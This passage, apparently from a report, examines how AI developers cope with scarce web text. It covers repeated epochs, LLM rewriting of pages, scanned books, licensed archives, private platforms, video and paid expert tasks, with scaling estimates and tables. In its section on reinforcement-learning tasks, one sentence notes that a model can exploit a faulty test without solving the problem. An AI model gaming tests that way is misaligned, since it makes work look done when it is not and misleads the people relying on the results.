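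All these experiments are much smaller than commercial training runs. Lovelace and colleagues used at most 6 billion unique tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, 5,500 times as many. Small differences between formulas become very large when the formulas are extrapolated to that scale.

Suppose a developer wants to train a dense model with 2 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, as the Chinchilla rule suggests, but has only 10 trillion unique tokens. Three more passes over the same text would supply the other 30 trillion. The table applies four formulas to this case. In one of them, from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), repeated text loses value as models grow.

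| Formula | Largest model used to fit it | Value of the 30 trillion repeated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | 27 trillion new tokens |
| Chai and Xiong | 361 million | More than 15 trillion |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 2.6 trillion |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simplest version | 1 billion | Less than nothing |

In the last row, the extra passes lower the loss by 0.006 but add a penalty of 0.014. The version with four constants gives a penalty of 0.56, forty times as high, although both versions fit the small runs well. None of these figures is a usable prediction for a model of this size.

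The studies even disagree about the direction of some effects. Qin and colleagues conclude that repetition becomes less useful as the number of tokens per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong find that it becomes more useful. Chai and Xiong's result is better supported for small models, because they directly compared measured results from runs on repeated text and runs on new text. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repetition from a fitted formula, a method that magnifies small errors.

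Results from larger runs are somewhat encouraging. The 8.7-billion-parameter model's validation loss was only 0.5 percent higher with four epochs than with the same amount of new text. Muennighoff and colleagues also point to Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model that kept improving over 4.25 epochs on its corpus. Nobody trained a matching model without repetition, so Galactica shows that four epochs can help a large model but not how they compare with new text.

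Repeated data may harm mixtures of experts more, since *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that they overfit to it more. Wu and colleagues found the opposite for a different design, in which a changing set of parameters is held at zero during training. With half the parameters at zero, the constant *R*\* rose from 4.4 to about 6.9.

A second pass over the same text is the least risky kind of repetition for a commercial developer. Chai and Xiong estimated that it was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as new text at every ratio of tokens to parameters they tested. Four passes could plausibly work too, especially for a model with a lot of unique text per parameter, as many overtrained models have. Planning on sixteen would be risky. A large company can find out how many passes work for its own models with test runs far bigger than any in these papers, but it has little reason to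 publish the results.

### More weight for old text

A shortage of new text can lead developers to repeat old text more, which keeps it from becoming a small share of the training mix. Suppose a developer has a corpus of 45 trillion tokens, finds 5 trillion new ones, and wants to train the next model on 200 trillion. It could go through the enlarged corpus four times, and old text would make up 90 percent of the training. If it could find 155 trillion new tokens instead, it would need to go through the corpus only once, and old text would make up less than a quarter.

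The other methods also reuse the same pages. A developer who follows Lovelace and colleagues makes fewer passes over them with a larger model, and every member of an ensemble trains on them too. Premise 4 of the forecast would hold in that developers would keep their old text, but the corpus would barely grow.

Developers would probably repeat their best pages more often than the rest, so an error in a trusted reference work could influence each new model more than the last, while an error on an obscure page might not. How much they repeat depends on how much they use rewritten text or data from outside the public web instead.

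## Rewriting web text with language models

A developer who is short of new text can also have a language model rewrite old pages, then train on both versions. The rewritten text is synthetic data, but each passage is based on a page already in the archive. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method for general web text. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report from the data-curation company DatologyAI, the makers of models including Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have reported using the method or gaining from it.

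### From old page to new text

The developer first chooses the pages. A program cuts each page into short passages, because models tend to leave things out when they rewrite long ones. Maini and colleagues set a limit of 300 tokens for this reason. A model then receives each passage with an instruction, such as to paraphrase it in the style of Wikipedia, turn it into questions and answers, or write a step-by-step tutorial from it. The table shows an invented sentence from the 2015 article on apple trees, rewritten in two of these styles.

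| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | we always prune the old apple tree in feb before the buds get going, but never in a hard frost, learned that one the hard way |
| Encyclopedia entry | Gardeners prune apple trees in February, before the buds open, and avoid severe frost, which can damage freshly cut wood. |
| Question and answer | When should you prune an apple tree? In February, before the buds open. |

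Both versions keep the month. The encyclopedia entry turns one household's habit into a general rule and adds a reason that the gardener didn't give. The question and answer leave out the warning about frost.

Next, the developer filters the output. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes deleting stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version" and discarding outputs of fewer than 50 tokens. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) scored rewritten pages with a quality classifier and kept the best tenth. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes comparing the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of its source. Finally, the developer mixes the rewrites with original pages. Maini and colleagues used equal amounts of each.

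### Rewriting compared with repetition

In a fair comparison, two models get the same original text and the same number of training tokens. One trains on the originals repeatedly, while the other trains on rewrites in place of some or all of the repeats. Five studies come close to this design, but they used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Model and training run | Repetition only | With rewrites | Test |
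|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 47.4 | 49.4 | Average of 8 general tests |
| Su and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.8 | 56.7 | Average of 10 tests |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens | 42.0 | 44.5 | Average of 22 tasks |
| *BeyondWeb* | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 45.5 | 49.2 | Average of 14 tests |
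| *Kimi K2* | Early version of a model with 1.04 trillion parameters | 23.8 | 28.9 | SimpleQA (short factual questions) |

Maini and colleagues gave both models 85 billion tokens of C4. A third model, with 170 billion tokens of C4 and no rewrites, scored 47.3, so doubling the original text did not help. About two-fifths of the gain from rewriting came from one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The researchers suggest that the rewriting model may have corrected misconceptions as it wrote, which fits poorly with their conclusion that rewriting cannot add new knowledge.

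The gain was smallest in the longest run. Su and colleagues at Nvidia trained one model on each high-quality page eight times and the other on each page four times plus rewrites in several formats. The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues is less strict because their rewrites started from all the pages that had passed rule-based filters, while the repetition run used only the best tenth. The model with rewrites therefore also learned from pages that were not in the other model's training data.

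*Kimi K2* helps separate two possible benefits of rewriting, less repetition and better wording. Ten passes over the original encyclopedic text gave a score of 23.8. Ten passes over a single rewrite gave 27.4, and one pass over each of ten different rewrites gave 28.9. About 70 percent of the improvement therefore came without reducing repetition, so the wording, or something the rewriting model added, mattered more. Moonshot AI rewrote each of its large collections of factual text at most twice.

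*BeyondWeb* also suggests that wording matters. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text and rewrites of the same text scored 49.2, while one trained on 20 billion different web tokens scored 46.2. But DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation, and the tests consist largely of questions, which rewritten text often resembles more than ordinary web pages do.

In these studies, the rewriting model had also learned from text outside the corpus it was rewriting, so it could add outside knowledge. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed most of that advantage in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They pretrained a rewriting model only on 5 billion tokens of educational web text, then used a stronger model's rewrites of just 1,000 documents to teach it to follow rewriting instructions. The rewriting model had the same number of parameters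 as the model that would train on its output.

The researchers tested models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters with compute budgets equal to 3 to 24 passes over the 5 billion tokens, including the compute for generating the rewrites. Training on the originals alone for more than about three passes raised the final loss. At every model size, the best mixture of originals and rewrites reached a lower loss than the best run on originals alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent at the smallest compute budget to 71 percent at the largest. Rewriting can therefore extract more from a fixed corpus even when the rewriting model has little information from other sources. However, the originals alone did better on question-answering tests at compute budgets of up to six passes.

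### Which pages to rewrite, and into what

The Nemotron-CC corpus comes from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are web text and 1.9 trillion synthetic. Su and colleagues rewrote 403 billion tokens of low-quality pages in encyclopedia style, mainly to remove noise, producing 336 billion tokens. From 451 billion tokens of high-quality pages, they produced about 1.5 trillion tokens in five formats. The synthetic total probably includes some original wording, because the researchers attached the generated questions and answers to their source passages.

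Rewriting the low-quality pages raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 52.5 to 54.0. The team also trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which also trained on 15 trillion tokens. The two models' data differed in many other ways, so this result is weaker evidence that rewriting helps.

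Nguyen and colleagues concentrated on pages that strict filters discard. They had Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, identify the purpose of each page and then write a better version. About 82 percent of the rewritten pages that remained after filtering came from originals that the filter for web text would have rejected. Loosening that filter from the best tenth of pages to the best fifth barely raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score, from 36.2 to 36.3. With a mix of rewrites and 60 percent originals, the model scored 37.5. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewrites scored 44.5, compared with 42.5 for one trained with twice as much filtered web text.

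Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) systematically compared formats, rewriting models and source pages in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They generated more than a trillion tokens and trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, usually half rewrites and half good web pages. The table shows average scores on 12 tests, with Google's Gemma 3 1B as the rewriting model.

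| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| With mathematics problems and solutions | 15.3 |
| With tables, each followed by a question | 14.8 |
| With varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| With tutorials | 14.3 |
| DCLM web text, no rewrites | 13.8 |
| With encyclopedia entries | 13.1 |
| With extracted facts in textbook style | 11.8 |
| The same good web pages, no rewrites | 11.8 |

Web pages rewritten as encyclopedia entries were better training data than the original pages but did not beat DCLM, a better web corpus. Pages rewritten as problems or tables did beat DCLM, though Niklaus and colleagues caution that this may be partly because those formats resemble the tests. Their best table-based text raised the score on a reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

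A small rewriting model was usually enough. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters produced better training text than the 27-billion-parameter version, and the lack of benefit from a larger rewriter roughly held when the models trained on the text had up to 6.2 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues had used a large model because they wanted it to fill gaps from its own knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues also found that a 4-billion-parameter model did better than a smaller one on their more demanding instruction.

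The best share of rewrites depends on what the developer measures. Niklaus and colleagues got the best results on their tests with 60 to 80 percent rewrites. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes training hundreds of models of up to 3 billion parameters. According to Roberts and colleagues, its best mixtures contained about 30 percent rewritten text. Roberts and colleagues themselves estimate that 32 percent is best for predicting varied web text in a training run of 10²² operations. For mathematics and code, their best share reached 100 percent.

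A 22-billion-parameter model used to test the 32 percent estimate had a loss of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained on originals alone. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis had projected that paraphrases would stop helping beyond 7 billion parameters, so this result is useful evidence that the gains continue at larger sizes. However, 22 billion is still small by commercial standards.

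*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese, points out that most of the evidence concerns English. Maini and colleagues expect rewriting to be especially useful for languages such as Finnish, where developers cannot simply collect more text.

### Text written without a source document

A model can also write training text from a topic or a short prompt. Early examples include TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and the textbooks and exercises used to train Microsoft's Phi models. Cosmopedia, an open collection, has 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories. The facts in such text come from the model that writes it, so the model's knowledge and tendencies limit what a collection can cover.

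Generating text from scratch works best for narrow skills whose topics a developer can list in advance, such as programming exercises or stories in a small vocabulary. Rewriting suits broad knowledge better because the web covers far more subjects than anyone could list. In tests with 8-billion-parameter models, *BeyondWeb* reports an average benchmark score of 58.6 percent when Cosmopedia made up 40 percent of the training text and 61.1 percent when rewrites from Nemotron-CC did. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so training had to repeat it, which may explain part of the difference.

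Much of Cosmopedia's benefit also seems to come from having more information in each token. In a smaller test, plain summaries of web pages, written by an 8-billion-parameter model, did about as well as Cosmopedia, at roughly 47 percent each.

### Errors, lost variety and cost

Su and colleagues did not check whether their rewrites were accurate. When they rewrote low-quality pages, the average over all tests rose, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced misinformation. Nguyen and colleagues found that their rewrites improved results on tests of factual accuracy, but they warn of invented content. *Kimi K2* lists factual accuracy and hallucination as unsolved problems for wider use. Its check that a rewrite is similar in meaning to the original should catch a passage that has changed subject but could easily miss a wrong date.

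Some developers restrict what the model may change. *RePro* (2025) describes training a rewriting model to stay faithful to its source. It compares this with ProX, in which a small model cleans up a page with short editing programs instead of rewriting it.

Faithful rewriting preserves the source's errors and can multiply them. A mistake on a page that Su and colleagues rated highly could appear in the original and in five rewrites. If new wording helps a model learn facts, as the SimpleQA results suggest, it probably helps the model learn mistakes too.

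Rewritten text is also less varied. Nguyen and colleagues counted distinct pairs of adjacent words in samples of equal length and found the most in the original web pages. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 mathematics problems written by the model Qwen 3 began with "Problem:". SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, followed instructions less reliably but varied its openings more, and models trained on its output performed better.

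Training on the original text as well as the rewrites limits this loss and the risk of model collapse. Niklaus and colleagues found that training on tutorials alone gave a score of 12.3, while training on a mix of tutorials and web pages gave 14.3. Maini and colleagues found that models trained only on rewrites were worse at predicting ordinary text, which contains typos, symbols and odd formatting that the rewriting model had removed.

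The compute needed to rewrite text depends mainly on the size of the rewriting model. Roberts and colleagues count four operations per parameter for each rewritten token, two to read the source and two to write the new version. Training a new model on that token then takes six operations per active parameter. Suppose DeepSeek rewrote 10 trillion tokens for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters. A 1.7-billion-parameter rewriting model would add about 2 percent to the compute for training on those tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter one would add about 95 percent.

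Measured running times differ almost as much. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, an open collection of 486 billion rewritten tokens, in about 14,700 processor hours. They estimate that producing 400 billion tokens by the method of Nguyen and colleagues takes about 352,000 hours. A developer can train several models on text that was rewritten once, which is a reason to reuse the rewrites, along with the original pages, for the next generation of models.

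### Whether a rewritten corpus is still the same corpus

The strongest reason to count rewritten text as the same web text is its source. Every page behind the Nemotron-CC rewrites came from Common Crawl. Maini and colleagues used a numerical measure of meaning and found that rewrites were much closer to their originals than unrelated pages were to each other. The facts that a rewriting model adds come largely from its own training text, much of which is also web text. Rewriting therefore does little to fill gaps in what the web covers.

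Rewriting can still bring in material that the developer's corpus lacked. In the 22-billion-parameter test by Roberts and colleagues, about a third of the average improvement came from better prediction of program code. The rewriting model had trained on large collections of code, while the corpus consisted of educational web pages. Nguyen and colleagues found the largest changes in short pages and product listings, where the model had little to paraphrase and wrote more of the content itself.

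Whether a rewritten document counts as the same document depends on the method. A faithful paraphrase is a new version of an old document, like a translation. A page that earlier filters rejected is new to the training data, and a substantially expanded version is closer to a new document. The clearest difference is in the kind of text, since developers rewrite pages to get formats that are rare online. DatologyAI estimates, for example, that conversational text makes up less than 2.7 percent of the web.

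The share of old text depends on whether rewrites count as old. In Nemotron-CC, original web text makes up 70 percent of the tokens, and the rest also derives from web pages. Rewriting, like repetition, gives the best old pages more weight. The high-quality pages that Su and colleagues rewrote supply about a tenth of the original web text, but together with their rewrites they account for nearly a third of the corpus.

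A faithfully rewritten corpus is best treated as the same corpus in edited form when tracing facts and errors from one model to the next, but as a different corpus when predicting a model's style or its skill at answering questions. The experiments also give developers a reason to keep the originals, consistent with premise 4, because models trained on a mixture of original and rewritten text usually performed better than models trained on rewrites alone.

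If a developer discarded the originals, a search for old documents would be misleading. Neither rewrite of the apple-tree sentence shares five consecutive words with the original, so the near-copy detection used for FineWeb would not match them to it, even though the advice about February came from the 2015 page.

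## Text and other data from outside the public web

Repetition and rewriting both depend on pages a developer already has. Books, private messages, licensed archives and video could supply material that was never on the open web. Premise 3 of the forecast, that only the public web can supply enough tokens, is false if taken literally, because people have written far more in private than in public. But a developer needs legal access to the text at an affordable price, and training on it has to improve a model about as much as training on web pages does.

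### Printed books

The most detailed evidence on books comes from the lawsuit against Anthropic. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, then looked for a lawful supply. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey emailed major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse, and his team bought printed books in bulk instead. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper.

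Anthropic called its plan to buy and scan books Project Panama. Within about a year, the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, according to a Washington Post report on the court filings, reproduced in part in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026). It often bought them from used-book sellers in batches of tens of thousands. These figures suggest a cost of very roughly $10 a book.

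The court found that Anthropic's engineers used only some of the scanned books for training, putting a different fraction of the total into the training mix for each of two models. They tested the effect of using more, fewer and different books. The company planned to keep the rest indefinitely. It valued books mainly for their well-edited prose, because its customers wanted Claude to write well. The DCLM experiments found no benefit from adding curated sources to well-filtered web text, but they did not measure writing quality.

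Other buyers appeared in 2026, though most are hard to identify. In July, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, which runs a database of books, was offering to buy printed books in bulk for AI developers. ISBNdb promoted old books as free of machine-written text. It soon withdrew the offer and told Fortune that it had never launched the service. In *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, Sataua (2026) reports that a company called 2077AI asked Dutch booksellers for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, and for the cost of shipping them to China. The company did not respond to questions about what the books were for.

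The evidence about Amazon is stronger. For 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, reporters hid a tracking device in a bulk order and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. A worker interviewed for 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* described 20 to 25 scanners, a step for removing duplicates, and whole pallets of Japanese books. In City AM's *Amazon says it buys books in bulk to ‘improve products’*, Amazon confirms that it buys books to develop its products but not that it trains AI models on them.

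### How many tokens all books contain

The usual starting point is Google's 2010 count of 129,864,880 books. Taycher (2010) explains in *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!* that Google counted every edition as a separate book, so *Hamlet* is included many times. Weinberger (2010) argues in *How many books* that any such total depends on arbitrary definitions.

Estimates of a book's average length also vary. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, analyzed about a million volumes from Harvard's library, at least 60 percent of them from 1820 to 1920. The volumes with text averaged 247,000 to 310,000 tokens, depending on how a program divides the text. More recent books seem to be shorter. A sample from Books3, a pirated collection, averaged about 142,000 tokens by the figures that Villalobos and colleagues give. The lowest and highest averages imply

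130 million books × 142,000 tokens ≈ 18 trillion tokens

130 million books × 310,000 tokens ≈ 40 trillion tokens

Basir (2026) gives a figure of 30 to 40 trillion in *AI giants reportedly outsourcing to middlemen* but doesn't explain the method. The amount of distinct text is smaller because many editions repeat each other, although publishers have added many new books since 2010.

All the world's books could supply roughly enough text for one training run of 40 trillion tokens, but no developer is known to have anything close to all of them. Two million books contain only 0.3 to 0.6 trillion tokens. Anthropic's seven million pirated copies would contain 1 to 2 trillion, but many are duplicates, since the court counted 22 copies of six works by the authors who sued.

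Finding and scanning books would probably be harder than paying for them. At $10 each, 130 million books would cost $1.3 billion, less than Anthropic's settlement over its pirated books. TMTPost reports that vendors in the Anthropic case proposed scanning 500,000 to 2 million books in about six months. Even at the highest rate, one vendor would need more than 30 years to scan all 130 million. It would supply around 1 trillion tokens a year, whereas DeepSeek added 12 trillion between V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash.

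Open collections are smaller still. The public-domain part of the Harvard collection has 242 billion tokens, and the public-domain books and newspapers listed in *Common Corpus* total about 0.9 trillion. Google may have a much larger private supply from its scanning project. In July 2026, publishers including Hachette and Elsevier sued the company, alleging that it had trained Gemini on millions of books they had let it use only for limited purposes.

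Books mostly supplement web text, since much of their content is not online. A developer could use them to improve a model's prose or its coverage of obscure subjects, but they could not supply most of a very large corpus.

### Licensed archives

Publishers rarely disclose how much text a license covers. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, according to City AM. HarperCollins and Wiley made deals in 2024, according to Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*. Smaller publishers may get much less. Oli Huggins of Packt Publishing said AI companies offer around $10 per book for a permanent training license, which he considers financially unattractive.

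News licenses add little volume. Suppose a newspaper publishes 200 articles a day, averaging 1,000 tokens each. It produces 73 million tokens a year, or 7.3 billion in a century, which is about 0.02 percent of a 40-trillion-token run. A thousand such archives would supply about 18 percent of the run and, at $20 million a year each, would cost $20 billion a year. Part of the price of a real license may be for other uses, such as displaying articles to a chatbot's users.

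News licenses largely replace web text that developers used to collect for free. They reduce the risk of a lawsuit and give access to new articles from sites that block crawlers. Specialist archives are more likely to add text that was never online. Anthropic reports using commercially licensed and other private datasets for Claude Opus 5, but it does not name them or give their size.

### Private platforms and messages

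Private writing is the only source that clearly contains more text than a training run requires. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 760 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold more than 1,000 trillion.

The researchers extrapolated the platform estimate from the text on Facebook (which they put at 100 trillion tokens), Twitter (17 trillion), Instagram (8 trillion) and Reddit (0.6 trillion). They divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the total for all platforms. The four results ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, and the final estimate of 760 trillion is their geometric mean. The researchers expect it to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

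Even the Facebook figure is uncertain. The researchers assume that 3 billion users each write one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month. That comes to 6.8 trillion tokens a year, which they round up to 10 trillion, for a total of 100 trillion over ten years. Without the rounding, the total would be about 70 trillion. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) puts Facebook posts at 140 trillion.

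The estimate for messaging starts from 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps and an average of 5.66 words per message. It converts 5.66 words to 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token the result should be about 7. Correcting this error raises the annual total from 165 trillion to about 260 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that developers could use much of the text on social media and messaging apps. Training on it would seriously violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are probably of lower quality than web pages, and little is known about the quality of private messages. The text also belongs to competing companies, so no single developer could combine it all. In addition, WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them. Even if developers could use all of this text, the researchers estimate that it would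 postpone a shortage of training data by only about a year and a half.

The companies that own the platforms are in a better position. If a tenth of Facebook's 100 trillion tokens were good enough to train on, Meta would have 10 trillion tokens that no competitor could collect, which is a quarter of what a 40-trillion-token training run needs. Tencent and ByteDance have a similar advantage in China. Premise 3 is weaker for these companies than for Anthropic or DeepSeek, which don't own large social networks.

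### Conversations with chatbots

Chatbot companies also have their users' conversations. Anthropic's training data policy allows it to train on conversations if users opt in or submit them as feedback, or if it flags them for breaking its rules. Its summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions chats and coding sessions, as well as data from employees' use of internal models. The policy allows Anthropic to use this material in pretraining and later stages, and to reuse training material for newer models. Permission to reuse material is consistent with premise 4, but doesn't show how often the company does so.

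Conversations with AI models could provide a large volume of text, but the models write most of it. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. If users typed one word for every ten the models wrote, they would have produced 4.6 trillion tokens a year. Much of that text would be short requests, pasted documents or repeated questions, and OpenAI could use only what its terms and the law allow.

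User conversations show what people want from a chatbot and where it fails, so they are more useful for improving its behavior than for teaching it general knowledge. The chatbot's half of each conversation is effectively synthetic data. No company has disclosed how many tokens of user data it trains on.

### Images, audio and video

The totals that Villalobos and colleagues give for images and video suggest that visual data could easily make up for a shortage of text. But they depend on a guess that an image is equivalent to 30 tokens. The researchers chose that number as a midpoint between an estimate of 3 tokens of useful information per image and the hundreds of tokens that programs often use to represent one.

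The researchers' video estimate may be too low even by their own method. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or nearly 1 trillion seconds a year. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads would be almost 300 trillion tokens, but the researchers use 100 trillion. They then scale up their figure by YouTube's share of traffic to get 1,350 trillion tokens for all video. Scaling up the larger figure the same way would give about 4,000 trillion.

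Speech is easier to compare with web text because software can transcribe it. If someone spoke at 100 to 160 words a minute throughout those ten years of YouTube uploads, the transcripts would contain 20 to 32 trillion tokens. The real figure must be much lower, since many videos contain music, silence or copied material. Transcripts could still be a substantial source of text, especially for Google, which owns YouTube. Anthropic reports no audio or video in the training data for Claude Opus 5, but it lists speech-to-text models among the sources of synthetic data, so the model probably trained on some transcripts.

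Training on the images themselves seems to do little for ordinary language. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models at six sizes, with up to 3 billion active parameters. Both models in a pair trained on the same text, including text that accompanied images, but one received the images and the other blank placeholders. Their losses on ordinary text never differed by more than about 0.13 percent, and their average scores on 15 language tests were nearly the same. The models trained with images did better on some spatial tasks described only in words, such as navigation.

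In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding raw video slightly improved predictions of web text, while adding images with captions made them slightly worse. The researchers suspect this is because captions are too unlike ordinary prose. On a separate collection of notes, all the models with visual data did somewhat worse than the text-only model.

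Continuing to train an existing language model on video gave a similar result. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) reports gains of 5.1 points in image understanding and 2.9 points in video understanding, with no loss of text performance.

These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and larger models might transfer more from images to language. So far, though, visual data appears to add new abilities without making up for missing text. Much of this data also comes from the public web. Adding images can therefore reduce text's share of a training mix without reducing the developer's need for web pages.

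### Paid expert work and training tasks

Developers also pay people to write answers, compare a model's responses and design tasks. An expert who earns $50 an hour and types 40 words a minute without stopping would produce 3,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of nearly $17,000 per million tokens. Used books at $10 each cost about $30 to $70 per million tokens. Careful work on a medical or legal question would be much slower, so it would cost more per token.

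Data that people create specifically for AI training is used mainly in post-training, where a small amount can have a large effect on how a model behaves. Anthropic describes human reviewers judging several responses to the same prompt for qualities such as accuracy and safety. A judgment may be only a few words long, even if the reviewer needed years of training to make it.

Interactive tasks for reinforcement learning also contain little human-written text. A programming task might consist of a short description, a set of files and some tests. Designing one takes skill, because a model can exploit a faulty test without solving the problem. Suppose developers create 10,000 tasks with 1,000 tokens of instructions each, and a model attempts each task 100 times, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. The model would generate 10 billion tokens during training from 10 million tokens of human-written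 instructions.

### Could web text become a minority?

The table compares these sources with a run of 40 trillion tokens, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash.

| Source | Estimated tokens | Compared with a 40-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|
| One million hours of expert writing | 3 billion | 0.008% |
| A century of one large newspaper | 7 billion | 0.02% |
| Harvard's public-domain books | 242 billion | 0.6% |
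| Two million scanned books | 0.3 to 0.6 trillion | 0.7% to 1.6% |
| All books, counting editions separately | 18 to 40 trillion | 45% to 100% |
| Ten years of YouTube speech, upper limit | 20 to 32 trillion | 50% to 80% |
| Facebook posts and comments | 70 to 140 trillion | 1.8 to 3.5 times |
| All closed platforms | 760 trillion | 19 times |
| Private messages | More than 1,000 trillion | More than 25 times |
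| Images, as text equivalents | 300 trillion | 7.5 times |
| Video, as text equivalents | 1,350 to 4,000 trillion | 34 to 100 times |

The largest sources are either hard to use legally or poor substitutes for text. Most text that developers can buy is near the top of the table. Premise 3 therefore holds for most developers in practice, with Google and the owners of large social networks as possible exceptions.

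Web text could still fall below half of a training mix. In a 40-trillion-token run with the proportions of the *Olmo 3* mix, sources other than general web pages would supply 9.6 trillion tokens, so a developer would need a little over 10 trillion more from those sources to make web pages a minority. Two million books repeated four times would supply 1.1 to 2.5 trillion tokens, and ten million repeated four times would supply 6 to 12 trillion. The larger collection might be enough, but only if the developer gave books nearly a third of the mix. Synthetic data is more likely to bring web text below half because developers can produce far more of it, though much of it may be rewritten web pages.

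No published training mix shows that books, licensed archives or private data have displaced the web. Web pages dominated the GPT-3 and *Olmo 3* mixes, and the leading companies don't publish current figures. Anthropic gave the authors suing it over copyright a spreadsheet showing the composition of several training mixes, but took it back in April 2025. The dispute over the spreadsheet was still pending when the district court ruled that June.
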